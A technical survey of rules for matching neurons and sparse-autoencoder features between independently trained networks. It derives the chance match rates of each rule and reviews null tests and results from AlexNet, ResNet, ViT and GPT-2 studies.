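The researchers compared two seeds each of the image classifiers ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 on 50,000 images. For the tiny networks, they report that best match with reuse gave results highly consistent with soft matching. The choice of matching rule therefore mattered less in this study than the choice of units. The drop at 8 neurons probably occurred because the two small networks shared few learned features. For the ResNet50 middle layer, the researchers suggest that the neurons were already fairly unmixed,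 so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits.

The tiny networks provide the strongest evidence, because the researchers knew their true features. In the image classifiers, the researchers can't rule out that the SAEs built new representations instead of recovering hidden ones.

### Transport between activation patterns

Optimal transport can also be used to compare two features instead of pairing them. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, match SAE features from different layers of a language model, where decoder vectors are hard to compare because the SAEs learned to reconstruct different activations. For each feature, they find the tokens on which it is most active, weight each token in proportion to the feature's activation, and represent the tokens by the model's activations at one common layer. The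 distance between two features is the lowest cost of moving one set of weighted tokens onto the other.

This method assigns weights to tokens and does not split any feature among several partners. Once the distances are known, each feature is matched to its nearest neighbour in the other layer, and several features may share the same neighbour. The method therefore changes the entries of the similarity matrix but still chooses pairs by best match with reuse, so its match rates miss the same things as any others computed under that rule.

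## The match rate each rule reports for unrelated networks

Researchers need to compare a match rate with its chance level, which we can calculate for each rule using a simple model of unrelated networks.

In the model, each network has n units, and the n² entries of the similarity matrix are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Real networks differ from this model, sometimes by a lot, but it gives a baseline for comparing the rules.

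### Unclaimed units and mutual pairs

Under best match with reuse, a row's largest entry is equally likely to be in any of the n columns. So a given row misses column b with probability 1 − 1/n. The rows are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability

(1 − 1/n)^n.

If the networks are unrelated, the expected share of B's units that are no unit's best match is 31.6% for n = 4 and 36.6% for n = 96, and it approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as n grows. For large n, about 37% are the best match of exactly one unit, 18% of two, 6% of three and 2% of four or more. With 4,096 units, the most often matched unit of B would typically have six or seven matches, so a unit with fifty is a hub that independent random matching can't explain.

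If A has N_A units and B has N_B, the share of B's units left unclaimed is about e^(−N_A/N_B). This is 88% when B is eight times as large as A, and 0.03% when A is eight times as large as B.

For mutual nearest neighbours, take any entry s(a, b). Row a and column b together contain 2n − 1 entries, each equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that a and b are a mutual pair is 1/(2n − 1). There are n² entries, so the expected number of mutual pairs is

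n² / (2n − 1),

which is about n/2. For n = 96 it is 9,216/191, or 48.25. The count also varies little from one random matrix to the next. Its standard deviation is about √(n/8), or 3.5 pairs for n = 96.

The running example has two mutual pairs and two unclaimed units. Random four-by-four matrices average 2.29 mutual pairs and 1.27 unclaimed units, so neither count is evidence that the example networks are related.

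For networks with n and m units, a pair's row and column together contain n + m − 1 entries, so the expected number of mutual pairs is nm/(n + m − 1). With 4,096 units in A and 32,768 in B, that is 3,641 pairs, or 89% of A. Counting mutual pairs without a threshold between a small SAE and a large one could therefore give a match rate of 89% for unrelated features.

### Expected totals on a common scale

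Rules that choose pairs by a total over all pairs need a common scale. A convenient scale is the pair's cost, defined as the probability that a chance pair would be at least as similar. Under the independent model, these costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The formulas are simpler if the costs instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. This distribution has the same density at zero, and Aldous (2000) explains in *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* that only this density affects the limit for large n.

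With exponential costs, the smallest of n entries has an expected value of 1/n. Best match with reuse adds up the smallest entry in each of the n rows, so its expected total is exactly 1.

Greedy pairing takes the smallest of all n² entries first, at an expected cost of 1/n². It then has (n − 1)² entries left, all larger than the first pick. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the amounts by which they exceed the first pick are again exponential with mean 1. The second pair therefore costs 1/(n − 1)² more than the first on average, the third costs 1/(n − 2)² more than the second, and so on. The step of 1/j² occurs when j units are left in each network, and all j remaining pairs pay it, so the expected total is the sum of j × 1/j²:

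1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 96 this is 5.15. It grows like the logarithm of n, as do the upper bounds Kurtzberg found in 1962 for simple assignment methods. The late pairs account for most of the total. The first 48 pairs together add 0.20, and the last pair alone adds 1.63.

The optimal assignment has an expected total of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which is 1.63 for n = 96 and tends to π²/6, or 1.645. (So the last greedy pair costs as much on average as the whole optimal assignment.) There is no equally short derivation, but the case n = 2 is easy to check. Each of the two possible pairings has two entries, and its total exceeds x with probability (1 + x)e^(−x). The two pairings share no entries, so the smaller total exceeds x with probability (1 + x)²e^(−2x). Adding this up over all x gives 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25, which is 1 + 1/4.

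Marc Mézard and Giorgio Parisi predicted the limit π²/6 in 1987 using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and Aldous later proved it. Parisi conjectured the exact sum in 1998. Linusson and Wästlund proved it in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*, then gave a simpler proof in *A proof of a conjecture of Buck, Chan and Robbins*. According to the history in Mordant's *A central limit theorem for the random assignment problem* (2026), Nair, Prabhakar and Sharma proved the exact sum independently.

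These proofs also cover unequal sizes. The expected cost of the cheapest r pairs between n and m units is the sum of 1/((n − i)(m − j)) over all i and j from 0 upwards with i + j < r. (*Asymptotic Existence of Class Envy-free Matchings* (2025) prints a slightly different formula, which must contain a slip, because it gives exactly 1 for every square matrix when all the units are paired.) For large networks, pairing every unit of the smaller one gives these totals:

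| Size of B relative to A | Best match with reuse, A to B | Optimal one-to-one assignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1 | 1.645 |
| Twice as large | 0.5 | 0.582 |
| Eight times as large | 0.125 | 0.129 |

Forbidding reuse of B's units raises the expected cost by 64% when the two networks have the same size. When B is eight times as large as A, the increase is only 3%, because units of A then rarely have the same best match in B.

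### The one-to-one constraint barely lowers chance similarity

A 64% higher cost corresponds to only a small difference in similarity. The similarity of two unrelated units varies around zero, and its typical size is the standard error. This is 1/√d for the cosine of two random directions in d dimensions and 1/√T for the correlation of two units over T independent inputs.

Suppose each network has 4,096 units and the similarities follow a normal distribution. If units can be reused, the chance that a random pair is at least as similar as a matched pair averages 1/4,096, which corresponds to a similarity 3.49 standard errors above the mean. Under the optimal one-to-one assignment, the average chance is 1.645/4,096, or 3.35 standard errors. In GPT-2 small, where activation lists have 768 entries, these similarities are cosines of 0.126 and 0.121.

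Both figures are approximations because they give the similarity at the average cost rather than the average similarity. The true averages are a little higher (the largest of 4,096 normal draws is about 3.6 on average), but the gap between the rules should still be only a little over a tenth of a standard error. The chance level is high because each unit has thousands of candidates, whether or not reuse is allowed.

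Greedy pairing's large total cost is also misleading here, because half of its pairs have a cost below 1/n and therefore a similarity above 3.49 standard errors. The last pairs have high costs and similarities near zero or below, but there are too few of them to lower the average similarity much.

Aldous gives another reason why the one-to-one constraint matters so little. In a large random matrix, half of the rows keep their best match in the optimal assignment, a quarter get their second best, an eighth their third best, and so on.

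The optimal total also hardly varies between random matrices. Mordant reports Wästlund's result that the total's variance is about 1.77/n for exponential costs, and proves that the total follows a bell curve with this variance when the costs are uniform. For 4,096 units, the standard deviation is about 0.02, roughly 1% of the total.

### Match rates at a threshold

Let p be the probability that a chance pair passes the similarity threshold, and let c = np, the expected number of entries above the threshold in each row of the similarity matrix. If n is large, the chance match rate of each rule depends only on c.

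**Best match with reuse.** A unit has a match if at least one entry in its row passes. All n entries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−c), so the match rate is

1 − e^(−c).

**Greedy pairing.** Lower the threshold gradually, so that c rises from zero, and let the rule take each pair as it becomes available. When a share u of each network is still unpaired, (un)² entries remain. If c rises by a small amount dc, each of them passes with probability dc/n, which produces u²n·dc new pairs. The unpaired share therefore falls at the rate u². Since it starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 + c), and the match rate is

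c / (1 + c).

*Online Matching in Sparse Random Graphs* (2021) studies the same process on more general networks of allowed pairs. Its greedy rule adds allowed pairs in random order, just as greedy pairing does when the similarities are random.

**Mutual nearest neighbours.** An entry with cost x is a mutual pair if none of the other 2n − 2 entries in its row and column has a lower cost, which has a probability of about e^(−2nx). Adding this up over the n entries of a row, for costs from 0 to c/n, gives

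(1 − e^(−2c)) / 2.

**Largest one-to-one matching.** Call the units whose similarity to a given unit passes the threshold its candidates. When c is small, a unit's candidates, their candidates and so on branch out like a tree, which almost never loops back. Seen from one of its candidates, a unit is "free" if none of its other candidates is free. Let w be the probability that a unit is free. The number of free candidates a unit has is then random with mean cw, and it is zero with probability e^(−cw), so

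w = e^(−cw).

At c = 1, w is 0.567. The units fall into three groups:

- A share w has no free candidate. They can pair only with units that have several.
- A share cw² has exactly one free candidate and pairs with it.
- The remaining share, 1 − w − cw², has two or more free candidates, and each unit pairs with one of them.

Each unit in the last group gives a partner to one unit in the first, so the match rate is cw² + 2(1 − w − cw²), or

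2 − 2w − cw².

At c = 1 this is 54%. Richard Karp and Michael Sipser first analysed matchings of this kind, using a procedure that repeatedly pairs off units with only one candidate. The formula holds until c reaches e, about 2.72. Above that, loops affect the result and w splits into two values.

**Optimal one-to-one assignment.** Aldous gives the distribution of costs in the optimal assignment. For exponential costs, integrating this distribution up to c/n gives a match rate of 1 − c/(e^c − 1).

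The table gives the chance match rates in per cent. The second column shows the cosine threshold that produces each c for two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| c | Cosine threshold | Mutual nearest neighbours | Greedy | Largest one-to-one | Best match with reuse | Optimal assignment (exponential costs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.165 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
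| 0.1 | 0.147 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.132 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 63.2 | 41.8 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 49.1 | 66.7 | 78.4 | 86.5 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The match rates of the first four rules follow the order proved in the section on greedy pairing. When c is small, the rates are nearly equal, because an entry that passes the threshold has a probability of only about 2c of sharing its row or column with another that passes. If it shares neither, it doesn't matter whether the rule allows a unit to be reused.

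At a strict threshold, the optimal assignment finds only half as many chance matches as the other rules, because it sometimes leaves out a very good pair to raise the total. The last column probably exaggerates this effect for real similarities. On the exponential scale, the best entries are bunched together near zero, so leaving one out lowers the total only a little. Normally distributed similarities spread the best entries further apart, so the algorithm should keep more of them.

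### What this means for choosing a threshold

In the table, raising the threshold from 0.126 to 0.147 cuts the chance match rate with reuse from 63% to under 10%. A study that sets its threshold in this range could get a chance rate anywhere between these rates, and small changes in p, such as those caused by a few more inputs or units, would shift it.

A safer method is to choose the threshold so that c is about 0.01. The chance match rate is then at most about 1% under any of the rules, or about 41 false matches for 4,096 units. Differences between the rules then reflect competition between real counterparts rather than chance. The required threshold rises slowly with network size, from 4.6 standard errors for 4,096 units to 5.2 for 131,072. In 768 dimensions, these are cosines of about 0.165 and 0.19.

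The conventional SAE threshold of 0.7 is far above both. In 512 dimensions, the size of the activation lists that Lim and colleagues used, a cosine of 0.7 is nearly 16 standard errors above zero. Unsurprisingly, they found no matches at 0.7 after rotating one SAE's decoder vectors. A threshold of 0.7 requires close resemblance, which is more than is needed to rule out random directions.

Chance has a much larger effect on statistics that have no threshold. For two sets of 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the mean matched similarity is about 0.16 under either rule, the unclaimed share is 37%, and half of the units have a mutual partner.

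A study that uses a lenient threshold can correct a many-to-one match rate for chance matches. If r is the observed match rate, q is the share of unrelated units that would match by chance, and units without a real counterpart match at that chance rate, then the share of units with a real counterpart is (r − q)/(1 − q). An observed rate of 70% against a chance rate of 63% would mean that only 19% of units have one. The correction doesn't apply exactly to one-to-one rules, because real pairs use up candidates that could otherwise have matched by chance.

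The chance match rate also depends on the direction of the comparison when the networks differ in size. For best match with reuse, c is p times the number of candidates. If B has eight times as many units as A, a threshold that gives a chance match rate of 9.5% from B to A gives 55% from A to B.

### Why real null tests give different numbers

The independent model predicts that two unrelated networks with 40,000 neurons each will have 20,000 mutual pairs, give or take about 70. Dravid and colleagues found only 20 to 100 mutual pairs in their shuffled-text test, even in models with 2 million neurons. The prediction is therefore too high by a factor of at least 200 for the smallest models and at least 10,000 for the largest. If they had used it instead of their own null test, their threshold would have been half the neurons at every model size.

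The formula fails because it assumes the entries of the matrix are independent, and they aren't. When two units of A have similar activations, their rows are similar, because both units are compared with the same units of B. The shuffle applied the same reordering to every neuron of one model, so it preserved these relations within each network and broke the link between the networks.

If, for example, A's n units form groups of g near-copies and B's units are all independent, A behaves like a network with n/g units. The unclaimed share of B rises from e^(−1) to e^(−1/g), or 78% for groups of four. Each group can form only one mutual pair with a given unit of B, so the expected number of mutual pairs falls from about n/2 to about n/(1 + g), or 20% of n for groups of four.

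Duplicates on that scale don't explain the Rosetta null counts, though. For duplicates alone to limit 40,000 neurons to 100 mutual pairs, each neuron would need about 400 near-copies.

Dravid and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the following is inference. Hubs are the most likely cause, because they can reduce the count much further. Suppose that all the neurons of A follow one shared pattern of activity, some strongly and some weakly, some in the same direction and some in the opposite one. Suppose that the neurons of B do the same with a pattern of their own. After the shuffle, the two patterns still have some small correlation r by luck, and the similarity of a and b is approximately

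r × (how strongly a follows A's pattern) × (how strongly b follows B's pattern).

If r is positive, every neuron of A that follows A's pattern in the positive direction has the same best match, the neuron of B that follows B's pattern most strongly in the positive direction. That neuron has only one best match in return, so together they produce one mutual pair. The neurons that follow their pattern in the negative direction produce one more pair in the same way. The matrix therefore has two mutual pairs, however many rows it has. Real neurons don't all follow one pattern, but a modest number of strong shared patterns could produce tens of mutual pairs regardless of the model's size.

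Rare, very large activations could have a similar effect. If many neurons of A have a very large activation at the same text position, and the shuffle happens to move a very large activation of a B neuron there, all of those A neurons may choose that neuron as their partner. Counting how many neurons choose each partner after the shuffle would test both explanations. If hubs are responsible, a few partners will account for most of the choices.

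Dependence affects threshold-based rates differently. The expected number of entries that pass is still n²p, but the passing entries tend to clump in the same rows and columns, so fewer units have a match on average and the rate varies more from one shuffle to the next. Heavy-tailed activations can also make p much larger than a normal distribution suggests. Researchers can therefore use the formulas to identify which statistics to worry about, but they have to estimate the chance level from the data.

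### Running the rule again inside the null test

A null test for a matching rule has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity matrix, apply the rule, and record the match rate or mean matched similarity.
2. Break the link between the two networks while preserving the relations within each one. For example, rotate all of one SAE's decoder vectors together, or reorder the inputs of one network in the same way for all its units.
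3. Compute the similarity matrix again and apply the same rule to it from scratch, including any filters and thresholds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The average result is the chance level.

It is easy to get the third step wrong by comparing the mean similarity of the pairs the rule found in the real data with that of random pairs. Random pairs have a mean near zero, but the rule chooses pairs for their similarity. With 4,096 random directions on each side, the optimal assignment returns pairs whose similarities average about 3.4 standard errors above zero. The standard error of an average over 4,096 pairs is 64 times smaller than that of a single pair, so the result would appear to be more than 200 standard errors above chance, even though the two sets of vectors are unrelated.

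Shuffling the labels of the units is no better. None of the rules uses the labels, so each would find the same pairs and return the same score. Shuffling the entries of the similarity matrix does produce a null, but that null is the independent model, which Dravid and colleagues' counts show can be far from the truth.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a suitable null test in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three models that process video, sound and text together. From each SAE, they selected the features whose activity best followed brain scans of people watching the sitcom *Friends*, which gave 185, 184 and 190 features. For each pair of models, they computed the absolute correlations between features over 13,383 moments of the show and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the optimal one-to-one assignment. The mean matched similarities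 were 0.526, 0.534 and 0.507.

The null test shifted all the activations of one model along the show by the same number of moments, moving whatever ran off the end back to the beginning. A shift keeps neighbouring moments together, so activity at one moment still resembles activity at the next. Shuffling the moments individually would destroy that smoothness and make chance correlations look smaller than they are. The test used all 12,044 shifts between 5% and 95% of the length of the recording and solved the assignment problem again at each one. It left out the smallest shifts because they barely separate the two series.

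The highest mean matched similarity at any shift was 0.038, 0.039 and 0.038 for the three pairs of models, less than a thirteenth of the values at the true alignment. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore at most 1 in 12,045 for each pair.

Under the independent model, the chance mean is about 0.023 for matrices of this size. Pairs chosen at random, without the Hungarian algorithm, would average about 0.007. The observed maximum of 0.038 is higher than both, partly because it is the largest of 12,044 values and partly because neighbouring moments are not independent. Zhang and colleagues don't report the average over the shifts, which would be the actual chance level.

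The study selected the features of all the models by comparing them with the same brain responses, and it didn't repeat this selection at each shift of the null test. Two features that both follow the same brain signal will correlate somewhat, even if they have nothing else in common. This probably explains only a small part of the result. If each feature had a correlation of 0.4 with the signal and the two were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 would require each feature to correlate at about 0.7 with the brain signal, and the study's predictions from whole models reach only 0.34 to 0.38 on average across brain regions. A stricter test would select features again after every shift, using shifted brain responses for the shifted model.

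The study also compared the selected features with equally large random sets of other features. The random sets had mean matched similarities of 0.037 to 0.042, but this is weak evidence that brain-related features are especially likely to recur. Two of the SAEs have 16,384 features, so a random set of 184 has about a 1% chance of containing any particular feature. Even if every feature had a perfect counterpart in the other model, two random sets of that size would contain only about two matching pairs and would therefore score low.

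Solving 12,044 assignment problems took little compute because the matrices were small. At a billion steps per second, the worst case is about a minute and a half per pair of models. For two SAEs with 16,384 features each, one solution can take up to 73 minutes, so 12,044 of them could take more than a year and a half. But the optimal total varies so little between random matrices of that size that a few shuffles should give a good estimate of the chance mean, as long as dependence within the networks doesn't increase the variation. Showing that a result is unlikely to be luck takes more shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with N shuffles is 1/(N + 1). Reaching 5% takes 19 shuffles, or up to about a day of computation.

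## What the first vision-network studies found under each rule

Li and colleagues ran best match with reuse and one-to-one assignment on the same similarity matrices, so the two rules can be compared directly on real networks. They presented a first version of the study, with one-to-one matching and a clustering method, at a workshop in December 2015. They added a third method, sparse prediction, for the version that appeared at the 2016 ICLR conference.

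Li and colleagues based their networks on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. The original AlexNet split some layers in two to run on two graphics processors. They removed the split so that any grouping of units would come from training. They trained four copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from different random initial weights. The copies classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly, so differences between their units probably don't reflect differences in accuracy.

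The researchers recorded each channel's activation at every position of every validation image, which for conv1 means 55 × 55 values per image. They then correlated each channel of one network with each channel in the same layer of another. They report match results for only one pair of networks, Net1 and Net2, and give best matches only from Net1 to Net2.

Correlation ignores scale, which mattered because similar units could have very different average activations. In conv2, a unit of Net1 that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27. But correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one unit's activation reveals about the other's. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same.

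### Where the two rules agreed

For most units, both rules gave the same partner, especially when the correlation was high. In conv1, correlations ranged from near 1 for the best matches to near 0.3 for the weakest. Li and colleagues also looked at the image patches that excited each unit most. In each layer, the patches for the eight best pairs looked like nearly perfect matches. In the eight worst pairs, the two units' patches were so different that the researchers concluded Net2 had no single unit for those features.

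When the two rules chose different partners for a unit, the one-to-one partner was often much less similar to it than the many-to-one partner. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because the networks use different numbers of units for the same job. In their example, one network has six face filters and the other has five.

The researchers did find groups of unequal size. Their clustering method divides the pooled units of both networks into groups, with high correlations within groups and low correlations between them. In one group, four units of Net1 and three of Net2 responded to green objects. But the researchers don't report whether the units that matched poorly one-to-one belong to such groups, or how many units shared each partner when reuse was allowed. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

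### Units with no partner above 0.5

Li and colleagues give the share of Net1's units that have no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The last column of the table converts these shares into approximate numbers of units:

| Layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 | Number of units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
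| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

In total, about 900 of the 1,376 channels, or 65%, had no match.

The researchers don't say which rule produced these shares. They mention one-to-one matches just before giving them, but the plots they cite show both rules. If the rule was best match with reuse, 92% of Net1's conv4 units have no unit in Net2 that correlates with them above 0.5. If it was one-to-one assignment, some of those units may have a good match that the assignment gave to another unit. The two rules would probably give similar shares, because they mostly agreed on the highly correlated units, and only those pass 0.5.

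Li and colleagues also plotted the mean matched similarity of each layer under both rules, but did not list the values. Both means were highest for conv1 and lowest for conv4. Li and colleagues write that conv5 was among the best-matched layers, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where conv5 has twice conv2's share of unmatched units.

Li and colleagues report no chance level. Sampling luck can't explain correlations of 0.5, since the best of 96 unrelated candidates would reach only about 0.01 over 50,000 independent images. But units with different functions in two networks may still be correlated when the networks process the same photographs, for example because both units are more active on high-contrast images. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of the similarity comes from effects like this.

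### Predicting a unit from a few others

A unit can fail one-to-one matching because the other network hasn't learned its feature, or because the other network spreads that feature over several units. To investigate the second possibility, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each unit of Net2 from the units in the same layer of Net1:

prediction for unit j = Σ_i W_ji × (activation of unit i).

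They chose the weights W to minimise

squared prediction error + λ Σ |W_ji|.

The second term is a lasso penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. One-to-one matching is the extreme case, in which each unit of Net2 has a single nonzero weight and no unit of Net1 is used twice.

The table shows the prediction errors. With the strongest penalty, the errors are all close to 0.5. That penalty should leave almost no weights, so 0.5 is roughly the error of a map that predicts nothing useful.

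| Layer | Error with no penalty | Error with the chosen penalty | Error with the strongest penalty | Average units used with the chosen penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.235 | 0.517 | 4.7 of 96 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 | 2.5 of 256 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | – | 0.496 | – |
| conv4 | 0.478 | – | 0.488 | – |
| conv5 | 0.484 | – | 0.477 | – |

In conv1, an average of 4.7 units removed 55% of the error, and the map without a penalty removed 67%. In conv2, neither predicted well: an average of 2.5 units removed 24% of the error, and the map without a penalty removed 28%.

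A unit can fail one-to-one matching even though the other network has the same information. For example, if a unit in Net2 is an equal blend of five uncorrelated units in Net1, its correlation with each is only 0.45, but the five together predict it perfectly.

Li and colleagues interpret the results as a mixture of two kinds of code in the first two layers. Units that match one-to-one suggest a local code, in which one unit represents a feature. Units that match poorly but are easy to predict from a few others suggest a slightly distributed code. They would have called the code fully distributed if good predictions had needed most of the layer. But the averages of 4.7 and 2.5 cover all the units in a layer, including those with good one-to-one matches. They don't report how well the map predicted the unmatched units alone, so we can't tell how many of the 17% and 37% it accounts for.

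From conv3 onwards, the map predicted poorly even without a penalty, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why. Part of the problem was probably how the map was trained. Without a penalty, the map can use any weights, including those it would learn with one, so its error shouldn't be higher. In conv5, however, the error was 0.484 without a penalty and 0.477 with the strongest one. Overfitting could also cause this, but it is unlikely with so many images. The poor predictions are therefore weak evidence that the networks learned different things in the later layers.

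### Matching groups of units by what they span

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) matched groups of units instead of single units. They represented each unit by its list of activations over the inputs. A group's span is the set of all lists we can make by adding multiples of its units' lists. The next layer receives weighted sums of activations, so it can get the same information from either of two groups with the same span.

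A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if every unit of X is close to the span of Y and every unit of Y is close to the span of X. A unit is close if

distance from its list to the span ≤ ε × length of its list,

where ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1.

An example from their supplement has two units in each network and two inputs:

- x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (0, 1)
- y1 = (1, 0) and y2 = (1, 1)

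The units x1 and y1 are identical, so they match. With a small ε, x2 and y2 don't match as a pair, since their cosine is only 0.71. But the two full layers match, because x2 = y2 − y1 and y2 = x1 + x2.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is one largest match, called the maximum match. An algorithm finds it by starting with all the units in both layers and repeatedly deleting any unit that is too far from the span of the other network's remaining units, until no such unit is left. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

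A simple match is one that we can't build by combining smaller matches. In the example, x1 with y1 is a simple match, and so is the match of all four units. If two networks share individual units, they should have many simple matches with one unit on each side. If the only simple matches are large, the networks share information but divide it among their units differently.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each VGG and ResNet image classifier design, starting from different initial weights. The maximum match was very small in most convolutional layers and almost empty in deep networks. It was larger near the input, which they attribute to the shared images and the small number of weights in early filters. It was sometimes larger near the output too, where accurate networks have to agree on the labels. Even in these layers, they found very few small simple matches, and they conclude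 that almost no single unit or small group of units learns the same thing in two networks.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found a match above 0.5 for 83% of conv1 units. But the networks were different, and the ε standard for a match is much stricter. Two single units match within ε only if their cosine is at least √(1 − ε²), which is 0.87 for ε = 0.5. If every unit had a cosine of 0.6 with one partner and were perpendicular to all the others, the match rate at a threshold of 0.5 would be 100%, but the maximum match at ε = 0.5 would be empty. Deleting one unit can also lead to more deletions, because it may shrink the span that the other network's units rely on.

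Wang and colleagues also found that two untrained networks matched to some extent, so a match does not necessarily come from learning. They think the untrained networks matched because their weights were drawn from the same distribution. They leave open whether trained networks learn different things or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) compared how often different similarity measures could match a layer in one copy of an image classifier to the same layer in another copy. It used ten copies of a ten-layer network, each trained from different initial weights. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole layers and gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, chose the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer from the other, did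 so 45.4% of the time.

The networks were similar mainly along a small number of high-variance directions. In the final 64-unit layer before the output, they shared about ten, the same as the number of image classes. Two networks can therefore have very similar layers under CKA even if few of their units have close counterparts. The test didn't include subspace matching or any rule that pairs units.

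### A rotation baseline for one-to-one matching

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) returned to one-to-one matching and added baselines that the 2015 study lacked. They trained two networks from different seeds on ImageNet for each of four image-classifier designs, then computed the mean matched similarity for each convolutional layer. To reduce computation, they used only the activation at the centre of each channel. Using a random position instead made little difference.

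They then rotated one network's activations at random, which turns its units into random mixtures of the original units, and solved the assignment again. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar baseline for GPT-2.

| Network | Lowest and highest layer means | Lowest and highest after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.202, 0.721 | 0.154, 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225, 0.791 | 0.143, 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288, 0.746 | 0.181, 0.599 |
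| VGG19 | 0.292, 0.799 | 0.171, 0.562 |

The rotation lowered the mean in every layer of these networks, so individual units do recur across seeds to some extent. Depending on the network and layer, the original mean was between 3% and 202% higher than the rotated one. (The researchers describe the 202% as a drop, but a positive score can't drop by more than 100%.) The effect was weaker in networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, and in one ResNet50 layer the rotated mean was slightly higher than the original.

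These baselines make high correlations in early layers weaker evidence that units match. The original means were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth, but random mixtures of units still reached mean correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 in each network's best layer. Some of the conv1 and conv2 units that Li and colleagues counted as matched at 0.5 might therefore have had no true counterpart. The rotation test didn't include their AlexNet design, so we can't say how many.

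Kapoor and colleagues also compared untrained networks, which scored lower than trained ones. So the design of a network doesn't explain all of the similarity either.

One reason why individual units recur may be the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero. The argument is that most rotations of a ReLU layer would produce negative activations, which the layer can't have:

1. A rotation that turns every non-negative list into a non-negative list can't have a negative entry in its matrix.
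2. Any two rows of a rotation matrix are perpendicular, so the products of their entries add up to zero.
3. None of these products is negative, so each must be zero, and no column can have two non-zero entries.
4. The matrix therefore has a single 1 in each row and column, which means that it only reorders the units.

This restricts which rotations a ReLU layer allows, but it doesn't show that networks trained from two seeds will learn the same units. A real layer's activations also fill only part of the non-negative region, so some other rotations might keep them non-negative.

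In vision transformers, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found that rotation made no statistically detectable difference to the one-to-one score at any layer. They compared networks trained from different seeds, matching the units of the class token, a special position that collects information from all the patches of an image. They suggest that the activations are freer to rotate because vision transformers use a smoother activation function than ReLU, and often none at all in the layer before the output. The one-to-one score for these units is therefore not evidence that individual units recur, because random mixtures of them match just as well.

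## How the rule changes reported rates for sparse-autoencoder features

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can learn different features if their random seeds differ. Published estimates of the share of one SAE's features that reappear in the other range from under 2% to about 75%. Some of this variation comes from differences between the SAEs, and the rest comes from the matching rules. Studies that applied more than one rule to the same SAEs are the best way to separate the two effects.

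### Reuse and one-to-one assignment on the same SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 may be active at once. They took one SAE as the reference and gave each of its features a reappearance rate:

p_i = (number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature i) / 95.

The match rate under best match with reuse is the average of p_i over all features, which was about 75%. Most features had a p_i near 1, a smaller group had a p_i near 0, and few were in between.

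Every feature matched one-to-one also has a match when reuse is allowed, so the 97.8% overlap with the Hungarian algorithm's matches, mentioned earlier, is the number of features matched one-to-one divided by the number matched with reuse. Forbidding reuse therefore lowers the match rate from about 75% to about 73%.

The rules can disagree this much only when features of the reference SAE compete for the same partner. Random directions in 768 dimensions practically never reach a cosine of 0.7, so competing features must really resemble their shared partner, which limits how different they can be from each other. If two features both have a cosine of s with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 2s² − 1. At s = 0.7 this is −0.02, so the two could be perpendicular, but at s = 0.9 it is 0.62. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their SAEs. If GPT-2 SAEs are similar,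 most strong pairs have no competitor, and the Hungarian algorithm should keep them matched.

The 75% match rate counts every feature equally, although features differ in how much they matter. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A match rate that weighted features by their contribution would probably be above 75%.

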